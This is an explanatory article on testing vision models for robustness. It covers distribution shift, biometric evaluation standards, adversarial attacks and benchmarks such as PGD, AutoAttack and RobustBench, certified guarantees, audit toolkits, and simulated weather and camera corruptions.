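# Testing vision models in real-world conditions: methods, evidence and safety certification

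## What laboratory and real-world tests of vision models measure

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image or a series of video frames and returns a description of its contents. Cars use vision models to find pedestrians, and border gates use them to compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph. Almost all current vision models are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers set these values by running the program on examples and correcting its mistakes.

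A vision model's output depends on its task. Classification assigns the whole image to one category from a list, such as "stop sign". Detection draws a box around each object of interest and names it. Segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement, person or sky. Depth estimation gives the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Tracking links objects across frames, so that a cyclist who disappears behind a van counts as the same cyclist when she reappears. Face recognition compares a face with one stored face to check a claimed identity, or with many to find an identity. Visual question answering takes an image and a question in ordinary language and gives an answer in words.

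To train a model, engineers collect images, label each with the correct answer (the ground truth), and adjust the network until its outputs mostly match those labels. They then run the model on images kept out of training, called the test data, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023), a review of the field, describes the training set as a sample from a theoretically infinite space of data whose distribution nobody knows beforehand. When the test data come from the same sample, as they often do, a high score shows that the model can handle more images of the kind its makers collected, but not how well it will handle other images.

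Distribution shift is the usual term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a street-sign classifier trained only on pictures from one region. In another country, the signs, languages and landscape are all different. The review treats snow in Florida separately, as a rare event within the original distribution that the training set probably doesn't include. Other authors don't make this distinction. For example, *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of several hundred papers, treats noise and other natural disturbances as another way that test images can differ from training images. The broader usage is convenient, but the distinction is useful in testing, because a tester deals with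 a new country by collecting images there and with rare snow by making sure the test contains enough of it.

The ordinary score is an average, and as Drenkow and colleagues point out, a model can do well on average while handling rare but important conditions badly. Suppose that fog fills one image in 200, and that the model finds 99% of pedestrians in clear air but misses every pedestrian in fog. Its overall score is 98.5%, half a point lower than it would be without fog. Drenkow and colleagues propose raising the share of images with the rare condition, keeping the mix of objects the same, and reporting that result separately from the ordinary one.

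Which rare conditions need this treatment depends on where the system is meant to work. Engineers define this in an operational design domain (ODD), which states the places, weather, light, speeds and users the system is intended for. For example, fog tests are necessary for a car meant for Scottish motorways but not for a robot meant for a heated warehouse. Without an ODD, the model's accuracy is not well defined, because nobody has specified which images to average over.

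### Whether an error exists, and how often errors happen

An adversarial test starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and searches for a small change that makes the model get it wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the result, an adversarial example, as a sample whose classification an attacker can switch to a class of the attacker's choosing, often with a minimal alteration. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack the tester tried within that budget. One change within the budget that causes an error is enough for an image to count as a failure, however unlikely that change would be to arise by chance.

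A real-world test measures how often errors occur under the conditions of use and what their consequences are. An error that occurs every foggy morning matters much more than one that occurs once in a billion images, which may not matter at all. The setting also matters. Failing to detect a pedestrian counts as one missed detection whether the vehicle is moving at walking pace on an empty street or at speed on a dark road, but it is likely to kill someone only in the second case.

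A vision model's robust accuracy and its error rate in real-world use can't be inferred from each other. Suppose that for every test image, an attacker can find a faint pattern of pixels that makes a pedestrian detector miss the pedestrian. The detector's robust accuracy is zero, but it could still miss almost nobody on the road if no lens or weather ever produces those patterns. A second detector could have perfect robust accuracy because it resists every attack within the budget on test images that all show daylight, yet miss one pedestrian in five at dusk, which would make it too dangerous to use in a car. Dusk alters nearly every pixel by far more than an imperceptible budget allows, so resistance to small changes in daylight images doesn't show that errors will be rare.

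Tocchetti and colleagues define adversarial robustness as a model's ability to maintain its performance under attack, and natural robustness as its ability to do so when images degrade unintentionally, for example in low light. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, lists RobustBench as a standard benchmark for adversarial robustness and WILDS as one for distribution shift.

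Drenkow and colleagues report that accuracy often falls by as much as 30 to 40% between clean and naturally degraded images, a loss similar in size to what adversarial attacks cause. They also found much less research on natural degradation than on attacks. Their literature search ended in July 2021, so the comparison is old, but the 2023 review made the same point. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), which covers large general-purpose vision models, still found that work on defences considers only a limited range of attacks. It recommends testing against shifted data and noisy or distorted inputs as well as adversarial changes.

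The best reason to include worst-case searches in tests for real-world use is that some users are attackers. Unlike fog, a person with a forged identity can search for a model's weak spots. If she can find the one input in a billion that opens a border gate, its rarity among ordinary inputs is no protection, so deliberate deception is part of the gate's conditions of use. NIST describes attacks that use physical objects, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. Tocchetti and colleagues open their survey with two failures of Tesla's driving software that illustrate the difference between natural conditions and attacks. The software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light in one case and was misled by stickers on the ground in the other.

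Worst-case testing also applies to natural changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing the small limit on pixel changes with "models of natural variation". Generative networks learn how a condition such as snow changes an image, and training then prepares the classifier for the worst version of that condition. Whether a change is deliberate is therefore separate from whether a test measures the worst case or the typical one. A tester can measure how a model performs in the worst plausible snow, or how often a known sticker attack usually succeeds.

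### Four kinds of test, in order of realism

The least realistic test, and usually the cheapest, uses software-altered images. A program adds fog, blur or noise to a photograph with known ground truth. The correct answer stays the same, and the tester can set the exact thickness of the fog. Collected images come next. These are photographs of real conditions, such as fog, to which people add the ground truth afterwards. They also show things that can accompany real fog, such as wet asphalt, headlights at noon and pedestrians in dark coats, which a program that adds only fog leaves out. In a staged test, real cameras record physical objects in conditions that the tester controls, for example a dummy pedestrian on a closed track under a rain machine. The last kind of test is field use, where the system does its job in its intended place and has to handle whatever conditions and objects it encounters.

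Adversarial attacks can fall at different points on this scale. Changing an image's pixels belongs with the tests on software-altered images, while wearing a printed pair of glasses in front of a working camera is a staged test. Whether a test is adversarial or natural is therefore a separate question from whether it takes place in the laboratory or the real world, although people often confuse the two.

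*Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for NRTK, a toolkit that simulates camera effects, calls diverse real-world datasets that cover the whole expected range of use the gold standard. It justifies less realistic tests on the grounds that exhaustive collection is prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible, and that few datasets vary camera properties such as aperture or focal length. The toolkit's makers have an interest in that argument, but it is hard to dispute, since a manufacturer choosing between two lenses for next year's car has no road footage from either.

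### The same ordering in the biometric standard

Biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or iris, has had a formal version of this ordering for more than twenty years. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) set out three types of evaluation in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, crediting them to earlier work by Phillips and colleagues. The same types appear in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the first part of the standard ISO/IEC 19795. A *technology evaluation* runs one or more algorithms offline on a stored collection of samples, either existing or new. A *scenario evaluation* measures a complete system in a prototype or simulated application, with a group of test subjects. An *operational evaluation* measures a system in a specific application environment with its specific target population.

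An annex to the full text of the standard, ISO/IEC (2021), compares them. In shortened form:

| | Technology | Scenario | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | Algorithm | Whole system | Whole system |
| Ground truth | Known, apart from errors in collecting the data | Known, apart from such errors and subjects' unnoticed behaviour | Depends on the controls and instruments on site |
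| Physical surroundings | Sometimes controlled at the time of recording | Controlled, recorded or both | Not controlled, ideally recorded |
| Subject sees the result at once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeatability | Repeatable | Partly repeatable | Not repeatable |

Staged tests of vision models correspond to scenario evaluations, and field use to operational ones. Tests on software-altered images and tests on collected images are both technology evaluations, but ISO/IEC treat them separately. Testers who use artificial samples, including modified real ones, must justify them, describe how they made them, and report those results separately. The reasoning applies to vision models with little change. With artificial images the tester controls every variable, so she knows the cause when the score drops; this is internal validity. But artificial images reduce external validity, the likelihood that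 the result holds in the real application. ISO/IEC also warn of bias when a system models images in much the same way as the software that generated them, as when a network is trained and tested on the same fog simulator.

The conflict between the two kinds of validity recurs with every condition that might affect the score. ISO/IEC allow four ways of dealing with such a condition. For rain on a camera lens, the tester can vary the rain and report its effect, keep the lens dry throughout, let rain fall at random across the trials, or ignore the rain if they judge that it hardly matters. A test with a dry lens may be the best way to compare two cameras, but it provides no evidence about how rain affects them.

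Even realistic stored images leave out feedback (see the table), which is the effect of a model's outputs on the images it receives next. If the gate rejects a traveller, she may take off her hat and try again, and ISO/IEC note that a person's first attempt may be more likely to fail than later ones. Similarly, a car that brakes for a pedestrian changes every image its camera takes from then on.

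For these reasons, "real-world" is a matter of degree. A collected dataset holds real photographs, but they are a fixed sample from the streets and seasons its collectors chose. Mansfield and Wayman observe that performance on such a collection depends on the environment and population it came from. Ten thousand foggy images from one Swiss valley are realistic evidence about that valley, but not necessarily about fog elsewhere. Field use is also a sample, since a year at one airport covers only that airport's light and passengers. ISO/IEC attribute the poor repeatability of operational results to unknown and undocumented differences between sites.

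Field use also makes ground truth harder to establish. When a gate turns a traveller away, it may have caught an impostor or wrongly rejected an honest person, and its log looks the same in both cases. A missed pedestrian is even harder to identify, because the detector records nothing when it misses someone. Testers therefore need a second source of ground truth. For systems that capture people as they walk past, ISO/IEC suggest that test subjects carry radio tags, which establish who was there without any action on their part. This works for volunteers, but the general public carries no tags, so testers have to rely on other instruments or on people reviewing the footage.

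The ISO/IEC biometric standard is also limited as a basis for testing vision models, because it covers only error rates and throughput, the number of people a system can process in a given time. It leaves out safety and security, and it expressly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. A face-recognition gate could therefore pass an operational evaluation, with real travellers in a real terminal, without being tested against a printed mask.

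Organisations can use the types in sequence, and ISO/IEC describe cases in which testers run all three, narrowing down the candidate systems as they go. When Walt Disney World was looking for a replacement for the finger-geometry readers at its turnstiles, it moved from laboratory testing through technology and scenario tests to operational evaluation, according to the National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010). However, the large majority of biometric tests are technology or scenario evaluations, according to the abstract of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2007), the part of the standard that covers those two types.

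## How adversarial-robustness tests and commercial audit tools work

An adversarial test starts with a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and may do. In most image tests, the attacker may change any pixel by a small amount. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to between 0 and 1. A perturbation budget ε of 4/255 therefore allows the attacker to raise or lower every value in the image by up to 4 on the original scale.

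This budget uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by the largest alteration to any single value. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared alterations. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them very slightly. The threat model also specifies how much of the model the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can see the whole network, including its adjustable values, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

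### Searching for the worst change

Engineers train a network with a loss function, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same number to define the attacker's goal. Given an image x, its correct label y and a network with adjustable values θ, she looks for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible within the budget:

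max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can try every permitted change. Even in whole brightness steps, a budget of 4/255 gives nine options for each value, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Testers therefore search, usually with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. The program adds a random change to the image, within the budget.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss.
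3. It moves every colour value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. It resets any value that has moved further than ε from the original to the edge of the budget. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often 50 or 100 times, and checks whether the model now gives a wrong answer. If the answer is still right, the tester can start again from a different random change.

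In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the size of the step and Π is the projection. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

A search of this kind can get stuck at a change that is worse for the model than similar changes but not the worst overall. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at many different changes, but the losses were similar. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that there might be rare, much worse changes that such attacks can't find.

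PGD is also the basis of adversarial training, the most common defence. Engineers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images.

### Why the worst case and the average case come apart

A simple model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a program multiplies each of the 150,528 values in an image by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero.

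An attacker who knows the weights subtracts 4/255 from each value with a positive weight and adds 4/255 to each value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0000157, but there are 150,528 changes, so together they lower it by about 2.4.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 4/255. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of values. That square root is 388, so the score typically shifts by 388 × 0.0000157, or about 0.006. This is 388 times smaller than the shift the attack causes, although each value changes by the same amount in both cases.

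If the program turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic formula, an image with a score of 1 has a 73% probability of containing a pedestrian. The attack cuts this to about 20%, while the random noise typically changes it by about a tenth of a percentage point. A tester who tried random noise a million times would almost certainly miss the failure that the attacker finds immediately.

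Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. They also showed that training on random noise protects a network much less than training on attacks. Their ordinary network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered with FGSM. Training with random noise of the same size reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

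Real networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)

In a direct test of the linear assumption, the output of real networks bent more along the FGSM direction than along random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The example therefore shows how many small aligned changes can add up, but its figure of 2.4 is not an estimate for any real network. Its figure of 0.006 is not an estimate of the effect of bad weather either, because fog alters neighbouring pixels together.

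### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the leading scores

PGD leaves the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

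- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that needs no hand-set step size and maximises the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR works in the same way but uses a loss based on the gap between the scores of the competing classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it still works when a model's gradients are useless.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein found that some attacks failed badly on some models but at least one of the four always worked well, which is why the variety matters.

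RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It generally excludes models with zero gradients, random elements or an internal optimisation loop, on the grounds that these features often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. Its organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a specific defence, and aim to list the lowest known robust accuracy for each model.

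The leaderboard has shown that some published defences don't work. In a RobustBench list from late 2020, an ordinary model with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, had a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Four published defences scored below 1.5%. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, only two points below the 46% they had reported under PGD.

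*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the scores of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The table gives the most robust model in each category and its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images. The last column gives the average loss in clean accuracy across all the listed models, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy of leader | Robust accuracy of leader | Average loss of clean accuracy |
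|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

The leading model gets about 21 of every 100 ImageNet images wrong without any attack, and AutoAttack makes it fail on about 17 more. The comparison with ordinary models is most reliable for ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every design exactly. Across the four categories, about half of the matches are approximate.

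Whether a robust model is worth using depends partly on how much accuracy it loses on unaltered images and on what it is used for. Border-gate operators who expect forgers might accept an eight-point loss in return for resistance to attack. In a pedestrian detector, the same loss could cause far more missed pedestrians than attacks would.

The top four models on the leaderboard all use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added to a network after training that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The paper's own adaptive attack, tested on a smaller network, was stronger than ordinary PGD, but the method kept most of its benefit. An independent adaptive attack would be better evidence. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leading scores may understate what is now possible.

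A robust accuracy means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Another, trained only against single-step attacks, kept a clean accuracy of 84.89% while its robust accuracy fell to 0.00%. Smaller changes, such as weakening AutoAttack itself, also raise scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a version of AutoAttack without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and reports that this gives scores about 0.5% above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper applies the same settings to every model, so its own comparisons are fair, but its scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

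### Certified guarantees

A failed attack shows only that one search didn't find a change that fools the model. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. For the linear model above, no permitted change can shift the score by more than about 2.4, so an image with a score of 3 is guaranteed to stay above zero, but an image with a score of 1 is not.

Interval bound propagation applies the same idea to neural networks. The program starts with the range that each colour value could take within the budget and calculates the range of possible results at every layer. If the lowest possible score for the model's answer is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so a model can fail this check on an image that has no adversarial example.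 The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate and the share that it still classifies correctly when attacked.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of the change that the guarantee covers as

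r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the noise strength, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the shares are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the certified radius r is about 0.32 in the ℓ2 norm. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of that size moves each value by about a fifth of one brightness step. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1, nineteen times as large. A valid certificate can therefore cover much smaller changes than an ordinary robustness test allows.

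Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. They give the example of a useless classifier that returns the same class for every image and receives a certificate every time. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong answer. The guarantees usually don't cover rotations and shifts of the image, which can change many pixels by more than the budget. Interval methods also restrict the design of the network and require a lot of computation for large networks.

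These objections concern how people use certificates more than the proofs themselves. A tester who knows the correct labels can count only the images that the model classifies correctly, which answers the objection about the constant classifier. But in use, nobody knows the correct label of the next image, and the objection about altered images still applies.

### How much a robustness score is worth

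A model that resists one kind of change to an image may not resist another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each image was scored on its most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A score for a single norm (the way the size of a change is measured) and a single budget (the largest change allowed) doesn't show this weakness.

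High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a model sorts objects as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four ImageNet models with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the models disagreed, for example with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two categories.

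Each model agreed with people on about half of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. When two models give opposite answers, a person always agrees with exactly one of them, so the average has to be 50%. The results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to create the pictures, are more informative. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap could be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the pictures were deliberately difficult and didn't always look natural.

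For ordinary models there is a more practical problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025)

 reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to an accuracy below 0.1. If almost every candidate for a job scores close to zero, the test can't help a buyer choose between them. The authors used a weaker attack for their main comparison for this reason.

The main arguments for adversarial tests are practical. A laboratory with the same model, images and settings can repeat the result, as Reznik and colleagues did when they confirmed the published scores of their four models on the same 1,000 images. The tests are also cheap, because they reuse labelled images and need no cameras, test track or bad weather. The weaknesses they find are real properties of the model, and ordinary accuracy tests can miss them. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model was 94.78% accurate, yet an attacker could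 defeat it on every image, and testing it on more images of the same kind would not have revealed this weakness.

### Open-source tools: ART and HEART

Audit tools package tests like these so testers don't have to program them themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source library of attacks and defences that IBM developed and the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm now maintains. HEART extends ART and offers a selection of its methods for testing models for the US Department of Defense. It belongs to the department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of testing tools that work together through shared software protocols.

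IBM divides HEART into three modules. After the tester supplies a model and test images, the "estimators" module wraps the model so that the other modules can work with it, the "attacks" module creates the adversarial examples, and the "metrics" module calculates the scores. HEART also records metadata about each assessment and has a graphical application for people who don't write much code. Its documented purpose is adversarial testing, including attacks that use physical objects. A tester who wants to simulate camera effects needs another tool, such as NRTK.

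An attack packaged in a software library may not work properly. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues summarised a comparison that gave 102 attacks on nine networks the same computing budget. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in a library called AdvLib but only 26% in ART. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. The full study, *AttackBench* (2024), covers more than 800 configurations and found that very few attacks beat all their competitors.

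This finding matters for any audit that uses ART, because a weak implementation of an attack finds fewer adversarial examples and so overstates the model's robust accuracy. The score alone does not reveal this error. ART's code may have improved since the comparison, but an auditor who gets a good result should still check it with a second implementation. The audit report should state the library, its version and every setting.

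### Commercial tools

The commercial tools are harder to assess because most of the public information comes from the companies that sell them. Several of these companies test models against natural changes, either alongside attacks or instead of them.

Advai, a British company, offers a commercial toolkit for auditing object-detection models that includes adversarial-robustness tests. According to *Advai*, a case study in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the toolkit alters trusted images with camera noise, lighting changes and rotation, and separately with adversarial perturbations. Advai uses it to examine the training data and to test the model before and after deployment. The case study notes that the toolkit doesn't cover every attack, that greater resilience may reduce accuracy, and that testers must repeat the assessment after any change to the model or its data. It also claims that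 adversarial tests are a reliable way to assess robustness to natural changes, but provides no supporting data.

In an article on Lakera's website, Deschenaux used the company's MLTest tool to test two families of object detectors, YOLO and DETR, with mild changes to lighting, blur and image quality. The tests did not include adversarial attacks. MLTest reports a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of images on which a change heavily affects the model's behaviour. The mild changes had large effects on both families, and YOLO models did poorly on blur even though their training had included one type of blur.

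That result is useful as a warning, but the article doesn't define "heavily", so an outsider can't convert the risk score into an error rate. The article is also inconsistent about model size, saying in one passage that larger YOLO models are generally more robust and in another that there is no consistent improvement. The page now promotes Lakera Guard, a security product for language models.

Robust Intelligence also demonstrated its product on natural changes to images. For *Avoiding Risk in Computer Vision Models* (2022), the company trained a standard network to recognise 40 types of animal. Its brightness test flagged four images that were unusually bright compared with the training data, and slight blur made the network mistake a sleeping tiger for a deer. These examples show what the tests look for, but the company gives no error rates, and the examples fall far short of supporting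 its claim that the product can eliminate AI failure. By July 2024, the company was publishing round-ups of cyber threats to AI.

LatticeFlow, a spin-off of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, was still advertising a vision product called AI Vision in March 2026. According to the company, it checks the data for unusual images, inconsistent labels, imbalance and leakage, which usually means that test images are also in the training set, and checks the model for "blind spots", groups of images on which the model does badly. These checks can reveal problems that adversarial attacks would not, such as a test score inflated by leaked images. The company advertises a 95% cost reduction without saying which costs it means or how it measured them.

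In April 2023, LatticeFlow (2023) announced a joint assessment service with DEKRA, a German company that inspects and certifies vehicles, buildings and products. LatticeFlow would supply the software and DEKRA its experience of independent assessment. The partners promised to follow the latest ISO standards for data quality and model robustness. The arrangement could help, because an outside assessor has less reason than the manufacturer to choose weak attacks or easy images. But the announcement doesn't name the standards, describe the tests or set a pass mark, so a safety certifier can't tell from it what a passing model has withstood.

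## Altering images to imitate weather, light and camera faults

A tester who alters an existing image can reuse its labels instead of marking every pedestrian again. The labels must still be correct after the alteration, which is a safe assumption for slight darkening but a doubtful one for heavy fog.

### Common corruptions and the mean corruption error

The best-known set of alterations is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 synthetic corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity, which gave 75 altered versions of every picture. The table lists the corruptions with the scores of ResNet-50, a widely used network.

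| Corruption | What it imitates | ResNet-50's corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Low light | 80 |
| Shot noise | Random variation in the arrival of light | 82 |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | 83 |
| Defocus blur | A camera out of focus | 75 |
| Frosted glass blur | A frosted window | 89 |
| Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 78 |
| Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards an object | 80 |
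| Snow | Falling snow | 78 |
| Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 75 |
| Fog | Fog | 66 |
| Brightness | Changing daylight | 57 |
| Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour | 71 |
| Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 85 |
| Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution image | 77 |
| JPEG | Image compression | 77 |

To calculate a corruption error (CE), the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

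CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Dividing by AlexNet's summed error rates adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Suppose a model misclassifies 30, 36, 42, 54 and 69% of images at the five levels of fog, and AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 231 and 350, so the model's corruption error for fog is 231/350, or 66%.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types. ResNet-50's scores in the table add up to 1,153, and dividing by 15 gives 76.9%. The published figure, 76.7%, differs because the scores in the table are rounded.

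ResNet-50's score of 76.7% means that it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the images wrong. Much of this advantage was already present on unaltered photographs, where its error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second, relative score, which subtracts each network's error rate on unaltered photographs first. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this measure, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. An engineer needs the relative score to see how much of the problem comes from corruption, but a buyer estimating how many errors to expect needs the raw error rates.

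The average also depends on the choice of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions weighted by roughly how often they occur in the real world, but the mCE gives frosted glass the same weight as changing daylight. The 15 types aren't independent tests either. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (2025) reports that, in tests of programs that estimate a camera's movement, results under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise correlate strongly with results under other corruptions. If the same holds for classifiers, the mCE counts a model's robustness to noise several times. A tester with a defined ODD can base the weights on that ODD instead.

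A more basic problem is that "fog, level 3" doesn't correspond to any measurable amount of fog. *MNIST-C* (2019), a similar benchmark of handwritten digits, uses levels chosen to make models do worse while preserving the content of the image. This is a sensible way to separate good models from bad ones, but severity is then defined by the drop in the models' performance, so a score can't show whether a car can handle the fog on a particular road.

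### Giving the severity a physical unit

*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) tests SLAM programs, which use a camera's images to map the surroundings and track the camera's position at the same time. Despite the title, the tests involve no attacker. They set fog by visibility in metres, rain by millimetres per hour, and motion blur by the camera's speed and exposure time.

Their fog follows a formula from 1924. For each pixel, the program mixes the original colour J with the colour of the fog A:

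I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd) and β = 3.912 / V

Here d is the distance to the object in metres, V is the visibility in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. The constant 3.912 makes t equal to 2% when d equals V. With a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian 10 m away keeps 46% of her contrast with the fog, one 25 m away keeps 14%, and one 50 m away keeps 2%. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern that does not depend on distance, so it can cover a near object as thickly as a far one.

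The tester therefore needs the distance to every pixel. Hefny and colleagues use recorded distances if the dataset has them, calculate them from a pair of cameras if it doesn't, and otherwise have a neural network estimate them from a single image. Errors in these distances change the effective visibility of the fog, because t depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility. If the network places everything 20% too far away, fog labelled as having 50 m visibility actually has about 42 m.

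To simulate motion blur, the program calculates how far the camera moves while the shutter is open and smears each pixel according to its distance from the camera. At 120 km/h with an exposure of 100 milliseconds, the camera moves 3.3 m. The method assumes that the camera moves straight ahead and that nothing else in the scene moves.

When the severity of a condition is measured in physical units, such as metres of visibility, a tester can search for the point of failure. A search program tests both ends of a range, then the midpoint, and keeps halving the interval in which a pass turns into a fail. Eight trials of the SLAM program ORB-SLAM3, on driving footage with simulated night and fog, placed the boundary between 24 and 21 m of visibility. The error in the estimated path was 0.3 m at 24 m of visibility and 28 m at 21 m. The same study's four preset levels skipped from 50 m to 20 m, so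 they would have located the failure only to within 30 m.

The manufacturer can compare such a boundary with the ODD and with local weather records, which also give visibility in metres. But the boundary isn't a safe operating limit. The main driving tests used only 200 frames, and an image-generating model made the night images from daytime ones. The search also assumes that performance falls steadily as conditions get worse. If a program fails at 60 m, passes at 40 m and fails again at 20 m, halving the interval may find only one of the boundaries.

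### Simulating a different camera with NRTK

The fog formula simulates changes in the air between the camera and the scene. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) can also simulate changes to the camera. The American software company Kitware developed NRTK from research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024). The toolkit's camera simulation suits aerial images best.

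The component that simulates cameras, NRTK's *PybsmPerturber*, has about thirty settings. Those for the camera include:

- the focal length of the lens and the diameter of its aperture, in metres;
- the spacing of the sensor's pixels, in metres;
- the exposure time, in seconds;
- the share of incoming light that the sensor converts into electrons, at each wavelength;
- electronic noise, in electrons;
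- vibration, in radians.

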